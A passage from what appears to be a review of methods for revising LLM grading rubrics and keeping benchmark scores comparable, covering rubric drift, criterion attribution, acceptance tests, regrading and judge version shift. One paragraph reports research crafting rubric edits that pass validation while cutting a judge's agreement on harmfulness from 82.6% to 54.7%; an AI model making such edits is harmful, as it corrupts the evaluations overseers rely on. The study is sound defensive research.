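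*Rubrics on Trial* tests each proposed criterion on two pairs of answers. For the first pair, a model writes an answer that meets the criterion, then edits it just enough that it no longer does. For the second, the model writes the best answer it can that doesn't meet the criterion, then edits that answer to meet it. The criterion is added to the rubric only if a judge prefers the version that meets it in both pairs.

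The second pair identifies criteria that describe only one way of doing something well. Suppose the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion is to check the options in at least two separate steps. Removing both steps from an answer may leave only the choice of 29, so the criterion looks valuable. But an answer could also explain in one step that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Splitting that explanation into two steps doesn't improve it, so the criterion fails the test.

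The table shows how often the resulting rubrics ranked the better answer higher, averaged over nine test sets.

| How the rubric was revised | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No revision | 71.1% |
| Revised by comparing rubric texts | 74.3% |
| Tested only by editing an answer that meets the criterion | 76.1% |
| Tested only by editing an answer that breaks it | 77.3% |
| Tested on both pairs | 79.2% |

This method still relies on a judge to recognise the better answer. On reasoning problems, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 89.6%, but on JudgeBench's coding problems it rose only from 67.1% to 68.5%. Yang and colleagues note that the judge may assess complex code incorrectly and suggest running the programs instead.

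Accuracy on such test sets is also an imperfect guide to how well a rubric works in training. Li and colleagues tested a reward model that gives a single score without criteria. It picked the best answer in 86.4% of cases on RewardBench 2, compared with 46.0% for a small judge using EvoLM's rubrics. But the model trained with it averaged 59.7% over twelve benchmarks, while the one trained with EvoLM's rubrics averaged 69.3%. The models Yang and colleagues trained with their own rubrics usually beat models trained with *Chasing the Tail*, but mostly by small margins.

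A human standard provides a stronger check. *SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) revises rubrics that grade how well AI agents follow written procedures, such as a company's instructions for preparing a report. A model reads some of the agents' runs and proposes a change, which takes effect only if it improves the grading of other runs. No change can remove a critical step from the rubric.

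On 50 held-out cases, the original rubrics covered 71.56% of the key points that human annotators had listed for each procedure, and the revised rubrics covered 83.70%. Decisions on whether to accept a run matched the human reference in 96% of cases with the revised rubrics, up from 82% with the originals. Unsupported requirements fell from 2% to none, so the added coverage didn't come from invented requirements.

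The exact figures depend on Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgments of whether a rubric covered each point. The task was also easier than finding new criteria for medical answers because the official procedures already contained most of what the rubrics needed. Revision helped the rubrics cover more of what experts had written down, but this didn't require finding anything the experts had missed.

### Where experts are still needed

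Expert-written criteria work better than model-written ones if nobody revises them. Models that Rezaei and colleagues trained on human-written rubrics beat those trained on model-written ones on seven of nine measures. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, a fixed expert rubric led to a HealthBench score of 41.8, compared with 38.9 for a fixed model-written one. When the rubrics were revised during training, the expert one lost this advantage, leading to a score of 44.6 compared with 45.1 for the model-written one.

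Experts are still needed. Physicians wrote the criteria behind those HealthBench scores, and without those criteria nobody could have seen that the revised rubrics worked. Experts also have to settle cases where a new criterion contradicts the accepted answer, or where a shorter or more cautious reply might be better. A model's own preferences are least reliable in these cases.

Writing criteria from scratch takes so much expert time that repeating it for every new generation of models would be impractical. The criteria in ResearchRubrics took more than an hour each. At that rate, the roughly 49,000 criteria in Rezaei and colleagues' two training sets would take over 50,000 hours. Many were probably much quicker to write, but even a fifth of that time would be about five years of full-time work for one person.

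Reviewing criteria that a model has proposed is a smaller job. Guan and colleagues' final rubrics held about eight added criteria per question, and rejecting the faulty 5% would leave a sound list. Reviewers may still approve criteria that sound sensible but don't improve answers, so they should see each criterion alongside pairs of answers that differ on it. They also need time to write their own criteria, because reviewing proposals won't reveal what every model has missed.

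## How to revise a rubric without losing its standard or comparable scores

Revising a rubric carries two risks, even if experts approve every new criterion. A series of harmless-looking edits can change the standard the rubric sets, a problem called rubric drift. A higher score under the new version may also reflect an easier rubric instead of a better model.

WorkBench, a test of AI agents on office tasks, illustrates the second risk, losing comparable scores. Styles and Miller (2026), in *WorkBench Revisited*, corrected faults in the 2024 version, such as tasks that asked about "more than" some value when the answer key sometimes assumed "less than". When they tested GPT-4 on both versions, it scored 49% on the old one and 57% on the corrected one. A program does the grading, so a change of judge can't explain the difference.

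Let $S_v(m)$ be the score of model $m$ under version $v$. A comparison across versions then splits into two parts:

$$S_2(m_2) - S_1(m_1) = \big[S_2(m_2) - S_2(m_1)\big] + \big[S_2(m_1) - S_1(m_1)\big]$$

The first bracket is the difference between the models, and the second is the change in the benchmark. Claude Fable 5 scored 98% on the corrected version, 49 points above GPT-4's original 49%, but 8 of those points come from the second bracket. The corrections made the benchmark fairer, so GPT-4's corrected score of 57% is the better estimate of what it can do, though it isn't comparable with scores from 2024.

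### What a model changes when it reviews a rubric

Asgari and colleagues measured drift on their 12 invented cloud systems. A model revised the rubrics for four rounds without seeing any labelled reports. It was told to look for ambiguity, gaps, criteria that another judge might misread and flaws that no criterion would catch. Sonnet then used the revised rubrics to grade 108 reports, including 36 correct ones and the 12 with an unanticipated omission.

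The researchers started from the hand-written rubric and the label-taught rubric. The label-taught rubric, which Opus had revised using labelled reports, contained the open criterion about other weaknesses.

| Reviser | Hand-written rubric: correct reports passed | Label-taught rubric: unanticipated omissions caught |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting rubric) | 97.2% | 100% |
| Opus, two runs | 5.6% and 11.1% | 25.0% and 8.3% |
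| Sonnet | 63.9% | 25.0% |
| Haiku | 5.6% | 66.7% |
| Opus, with the number of criteria fixed | 72.2% | 16.7% |
| Opus, allowed only to delete or merge | 100% | 100% |

The hand-written rubric became too strict, while the label-taught one stopped catching omissions. The revised hand-written rubrics caught as many as 91.7% of the omissions, where the original had caught none, but a rubric that fails 94% of correct reports would probably fail most reports with omissions even if it couldn't detect what was missing.

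The system with the exposed payroll folder shows how this happened. Its hand-written rubric had six criteria, and after four rounds with Opus it had nine. The new version required a report to recommend closing public access to the folder, to mention missing logs on a second storage account, and to name a minor weakness such as the lack of resource locks. The task didn't ask for any of these, though a security professional might welcome them. Every correct report on this system failed all three criteria.

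Opus deleted the open criterion from the label-taught rubric. The criterion listed credential and key-management problems among its examples of a further weakness, and Opus objected that the system had none. That was true of the inventory Opus could see, but the inventory used to test for omissions had one extra line, about keys that nobody had changed in 400 days.

The other revisers damaged the same criterion in different ways. Sonnet turned it into a list of known weaknesses. For some systems, Haiku wrote that the inventory contained no further weaknesses and added an instruction to answer yes unless the report omitted a problem it named.

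Drift also occurred on the two human-labelled datasets. Revisions using labels had made the RAGTruth rubric allow paraphrase, light inference and small imprecisions, which raised the share of faithful answers it passed from 42.9% to 71.4%. After two rounds of review without labels, that share fell to 48.2%. On SummEdits, the share of consistent summaries passed fell from 78.4% to 58.8%. The stricter rubrics did catch more of the bad answers, by 4 to 5 percentage points.

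Opus wrote that it had "tightened leniency clauses a literal judge could exploit". Tightening them is a reasonable response to false credit, but a reviser who hasn't seen any labels can't tell a loophole from leniency that people wanted.

Having the model write its own test reports didn't help either. Asgari and colleagues tried this on the overly strict rubric that Opus had generated. In every round, the judge gave the intended verdict on at least 71 of the 72 test reports, yet the rubric still passed only 5.6% of the real correct reports. The model had written its "correct" test reports to its own standard, which included recommendations.

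Letting a model only delete or merge criteria was the safest option, though not always harmless. On SummEdits, the share of consistent summaries that passed fell from 78.4% to 70.6%, but this is a difference of four summaries and could be due to chance.

### Working out what each criterion contributes

To judge an edit, a developer needs to know how much the affected criterion contributed to the grading. Counting the bad answers it failed is misleading, because three criteria that fail the same answer would each get full credit for it. Asgari and colleagues instead use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

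Take one answer graded under all-must-pass, and let $F$ be the set of criteria it failed. For any subset $S$ of the rubric, let $v(S)$ be 1 if $S$ contains at least one criterion in $F$, and 0 otherwise. In other words, $v(S)$ is 1 if a rubric made up of only those criteria would still fail the answer. The Shapley value $\phi_j$ of criterion $j$ is the average amount by which adding $j$ raises $v$, over all possible orders of adding the criteria one at a time. For this game, it has a simple form:

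$$\phi_j = \begin{cases} 1/|F| & \text{if } j \in F \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Adding a criterion that the answer meets never changes the verdict, so that criterion's share is 0. Among the criteria in $F$, only the first to be added turns a pass into a fail. In a random order, each of them is equally likely to come first, so each gets a share of $1/|F|$.

Suppose an answer to the warfarin question fails three criteria: naming paracetamol, advising the patient to ask her prescriber, and suggesting a follow-up appointment. These criteria can be put in six orders, and each comes first in two of them, so each accounts for one third of the failure.

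Labels turn these shares into three useful quantities:

- A criterion's **catch credit** is the sum of its shares over the answers that should fail.
- Its **false-fail blame** is the sum of its shares over the answers that should pass.
- It has a **unique catch** when it is the only criterion that a bad answer failed.

The table adapts a worked example from the paper to the warfarin question. A good answer doesn't need to meet the last criterion, a follow-up appointment.

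| Answer | Correct verdict | Criteria failed | Share for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fail | Bleeding risk | 1 |
| 2 | Fail | Bleeding risk, paracetamol | 1/2 |
| 3 | Fail | Paracetamol, prescriber, follow-up | 1/3 |
| 4 | Pass | Follow-up | 1 |
| 5 | Pass | None | – |

The bleeding criterion has a catch credit of 1.5 and one unique catch, answer 1. The paracetamol criterion has a credit of 0.83, and the other two have 0.33 each. The credits add up to 3, the number of bad answers caught. The follow-up criterion has all the blame, which totals 1, the number of good answers failed.

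Deleting the bleeding criterion would let answer 1 pass. If the follow-up criterion were deleted, answer 3 would still fail on two others, and answer 4 would no longer fail wrongly. Deleting either the paracetamol or the prescriber criterion alone would change no verdict. But if both were deleted, answer 3 would fail only on the flawed follow-up criterion, so a developer has to recompute the shares after each deletion.

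A criterion with zero credit can still be useful if it catches an error that none of the labelled answers contains. The calculation is also of little use for judging a criterion worth a few points in a weighted sum, because it counts an answer as failed if it fails any one criterion.

Asgari and colleagues applied the method to the 186 criteria that the revisers had deleted. Of these, 78 had a unique catch and only 2 carried any blame. The second number is low partly because the starting rubrics had little blame to remove. The hand-written one had failed only one correct report out of 36. But the 78 deletions that each lost a catch are hard to defend, and the 40 criteria that Opus added to the hand-written rubric carried more than half of the blame in its final version.

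### Acceptance tests for revisions

Asgari and colleagues compared four ways to test a change to a rubric before accepting it, as software teams usually do with changes to code. They used four of the cloud systems for calibration and the other eight for evaluation.

| Test | What it rejects | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Regression test | A whole revision, if it costs two or more right verdicts on either good or bad calibration reports, or misses an omission that the rubric used to catch | Accepted one revision that cut correct reports passed from 95.8% to 70.8% on the evaluation systems |
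| Freeze | Changes to criteria that came from people or labels, and new criteria that fail more than half of a system's reports | Let in harmful criteria that failed fewer reports, so one rubric passed only 83.3% of correct reports |
| Attribution test | Deleting a criterion with a unique catch, adding one with blame, or rewriting one so that it fails a good report or loses a unique catch | Let revisers delete the open criterion, so rubrics caught only 25% to 50% of unanticipated omissions |
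| Freeze and attribution together | Anything that either test rejects | Cut correct reports passed from 75.0% to 58.3% in one case |

The attribution test couldn't protect the open criterion because each system had only one report with an unanticipated omission. To keep the evaluation fair, the researchers hid each report's label when deciding which edits would apply to that report. When they hid the label of the report with the omission, they had no evidence left that the criterion was needed.

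A revision chain is one reviser's successive edits to one starting rubric. The combined test kept 9 of 10 drifting chains within 5 points of their starting quality. In the tenth, Sonnet rewrote the open criterion so thoroughly that the software treated it as new, and the freeze didn't apply.

The regression test also kept 9 of 10 chains at their starting quality, by rejecting every revision in them, and making no revisions would have kept all ten there. The experiment therefore shows that the combined test prevents damage, but not that it lets improvements through. When the researchers regraded two of the chains with three judges, no measure ended more than 3 points above its starting value.

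However, revision with a test can improve a rubric. On RAGTruth, applying only the attribution test to revisions that kept the number of criteria fixed raised the share of faithful answers the rubric passed from 71.4% to 85.7%. The rubric also caught slightly more unfaithful answers. On SummEdits, the combined test recovered only half of the loss, partly because people's tolerances were written as clauses inside longer criteria, which the freeze only partly covered.

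A revised rubric can pass a regression test on one set of labelled answers and still make grading worse on others. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, searched for rubric edits that kept the general criteria and passed validation on one set of human preferences but worsened the judge's choices on another. In the worst case, the judge's agreement with people on which answer was less harmful fell from 82.6% to 54.7%, while agreement on the validation set rose slightly. Requiring the rubric to also pass on a second validation set didn't reduce the drop.

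When Ding and colleagues optimised rubrics only for accuracy on the validation set, the same judge's agreement with people on the other set changed by between −4.7 and +2.4 points. Few rubric revisions are attacks, so this range is a better guide to what an ordinary revision might do than the 27.9-point figure, which shows how much validation can miss.

Labelling is the main burden of these tests. A question-specific criterion needs labelled answers to its own question, and Asgari and colleagues recommend at least two examples of each rare flaw per system. For a benchmark with 5,000 questions, even one such flaw per question would require 10,000 labelled answers per system. Most developers will have to settle for a regression test on a sample of questions and a rule against models changing criteria written by experts.

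### Regrading old answers

A revised rubric can keep its standard and still produce scores that aren't comparable with earlier ones. The most direct remedy is to store every model's answers and grade them again when the rubric changes. This avoids rerunning old models, which may no longer be available.

In October 2026, *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark on Australian clinical policy, corrected the key for one question, about acute rheumatic fever, because it didn't match the current guideline. It rescored the stored replies and published the results under a new version number. It also states which earlier versions changed the scoring, so readers can tell which scores are comparable.

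If the judge grades each criterion in a separate call, only the changed criteria need regrading. Regrading a tenth of HealthBench's criteria would take about 4,900 judge calls per older model. If the judge reads the criteria together, it's safer to regrade the whole answer, because a new criterion can affect the verdicts on the others.

Regrading can itself go wrong. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. A new release had changed the criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks. When Liu regraded 800 stored results under the new criteria, 77 changed, some to pass and others to fail. Changes in the models' scores ranged from −7 to +2.5 points, and two models swapped places in the ranking.

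On telecom tasks, the regrading software misread how four older files had been recorded and rebuilt the test environment without some of its tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the software raised no error. Liu recommends that maintainers use a single, fixed version of the grading code for each set of scores and, after every regrade, publish a list of what changed. Such a list would have made the telecom failure obvious.

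If regrading everything is too expensive, maintainers can run the same few models under both versions, as *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends. One model isn't enough. On the airline tasks, the same change lowered one model's score by 7 points and raised another's by 2.5, so adding a constant to every score would not have corrected the table.

Regrading makes scores comparable, but the new rubric can still favor recent models. If the new criteria came from comparing recent models' answers, they describe what those models do well. An older model may lose points for lacking something nobody expected when it was released, and get no credit for strengths nobody looked for.

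The judge has to stay the same as well. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) kept the prompts and the score threshold fixed and replaced Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2. Of the proposals in the top 30%, 59% changed, and the new judge gave 93% of all proposals the same score. Newer judges aren't consistently stricter or more lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that essay scores moved by 133 points in one direction between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and by 125 points in the other between two versions of Amazon's Nova Lite. A shift of 133 points is two-thirds of a scoring level on each of five skills.

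*ROSE* (2026), a method for grading database queries that models write from plain-language requests, labels each score with the judge's name and release month. Its maintainers replace the judge only if a new one agrees better with experts on all four of their measures, and they keep earlier scores under the old label. The labels prevent false comparisons between old and new scores, but they don't put them on one scale.

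### Putting two versions on one scale

Maintainers can also keep a fixed core of criteria, worded identically in every version, and report its score separately. DR Tulu's training used a similar split between permanent and changing criteria. If the judge and questions also stay the same, a rise in the core score can't come from easier criteria. But over time more answers meet all the core criteria, so the core score distinguishes less between them, and it doesn't measure performance on the new criteria.

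Item response theory, which test designers use to compare people who took different versions of an exam, can use the shared criteria to link the rest. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that answer $i$ meets criterion $c$ is

$$P(Y_{ic}=1) = \sigma\big(\gamma_c(\theta_i - \beta_c)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of the answer and $\beta_c$ is the difficulty of the criterion, meaning the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of meeting it. The discrimination $\gamma_c$ measures how sharply that chance rises with quality. The same formula can describe a model's average quality across many answers.

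Suppose every $\gamma_c$ is 1 and half the criteria in each version are shared, because the revisers replaced the easy half of the old version with harder criteria.

| Criteria | Difficulty | Older model, quality 0 | Newer model, quality 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the old version | −1 | 73% met | – |
| In both versions | 0 | 50% met | 73% met |
| Only in the new version | 2 | – | 27% met |
| **Total score** | | **62%** | **50%** |

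The newer model gets a lower total but is better, since it meets 73% of the shared criteria and the older model meets only 50%. The shared criteria also help show how hard the new criteria are. A model of quality 1 meets 27% of the new criteria, so by the formula their difficulty must be 2.

The two versions need shared criteria, or anchors, because adding the same number to every quality and difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Someone who analysed the new version alone could set the newer model's quality to 0, the anchors' difficulty to −1 and the new criteria's difficulty to 1, and these values would fit the results as well as if each were 1 higher. The anchors had a difficulty of 0 in the old version, so adding 1 to every value in the new version puts both versions on the same scale.

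Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, tested this kind of linking on search results. A judge first compared the documents found for each query, which ranked them finely but gave each query its own scale. The judge also checked every document against the same five yes-or-no criteria, from whether it was on topic to whether it treated the topic in depth. For document $i$ and query $j$, the researchers then converted the comparison score $\hat\theta_i$ to a common scale:

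$$\tilde\theta_{ij} = \tau_j\hat\theta_i + \alpha_j$$

The shared criteria determine the stretch $\tau_j$ and the shift $\alpha_j$ for each query. Because $\tau_j$ is positive, this rescaling keeps documents within a query in the same order and changes only comparisons between queries.

The researchers checked the result against 7,080 grades from 46 people who hadn't seen the scores. Calibration raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. Five shared criteria were therefore enough to correct much of the mismatch between scales.

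This evidence is encouraging but indirect. Schmidt and colleagues graded documents rather than model answers, and linked different queries under one rubric rather than successive versions of a rubric. Linking versions also requires the anchors to stay equally difficult over time, and training can change their difficulty. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, for example, the trained model met far more of the safety-disclaimer criteria, although judges without a rubric thought its answers had got worse. If those criteria were anchors, the extra disclaimers would count as higher quality and raise the model's estimated quality on the whole scale.

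As a precaution, the analyst can use several kinds of anchors and check whether scores on them change by similar amounts. If a newer model improves by about the same amount on most anchors but by far more on those that check for disclaimers, the disclaimer criteria have probably become easier to meet, and the analyst should drop them as anchors. When completeness improves and accuracy declines, a single quality score can't describe the change, so it is better to link completeness and accuracy scores separately.

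Question-specific rubrics make anchors harder to find, because two questions may share no criteria. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict a criterion's difficulty from its text and the question. Its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.38 to 0.48 with the measured difficulties, which is too weak to replace real anchors. The researchers also had to keep updating the network as the model they were training changed.

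### Judges that age

A judge may become less accurate as the answers change, even if the rubric and the judge stay the same. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* by training three open models as judges. Each judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, in both orders, and had to pick the correct one each time. They trained some judges on answers from older, weaker models and others on answers from newer, stronger ones.

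On competition mathematics, judges trained on the older models' answers were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on the newer models' answers. Part of this drop may be only because stronger models make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any judge to spot. Comparing differently trained judges on the same new answers is a better test. In that comparison, judges trained on newer answers were more accurate in all nine combinations of model and training method, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

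Retraining didn't make the judges much worse at grading old answers. Their accuracy ranged from 3.3 points lower to 2.1 points higher than that of judges trained on those answers. A maintainer can therefore regrade stored answers with the retrained judge instead of keeping the old judge for old models. On newer answers, further training of an existing judge matched or nearly matched training from scratch for two of the three models and closed about half of the gap for the third.

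The models that wrote the answers date from 2024 and early 2025, and the judges worked without rubrics. A rubric might keep a judge accurate for longer, since it supplies some of the knowledge that an old judge lacks, but Singh and colleagues didn't test this. They found that nearly all the judges were less accurate, by up to 10.2 points, on questions they hadn't seen in training. A benchmark that adds questions should therefore check a trained judge against human labels or known answers on the new questions before publishing scores.
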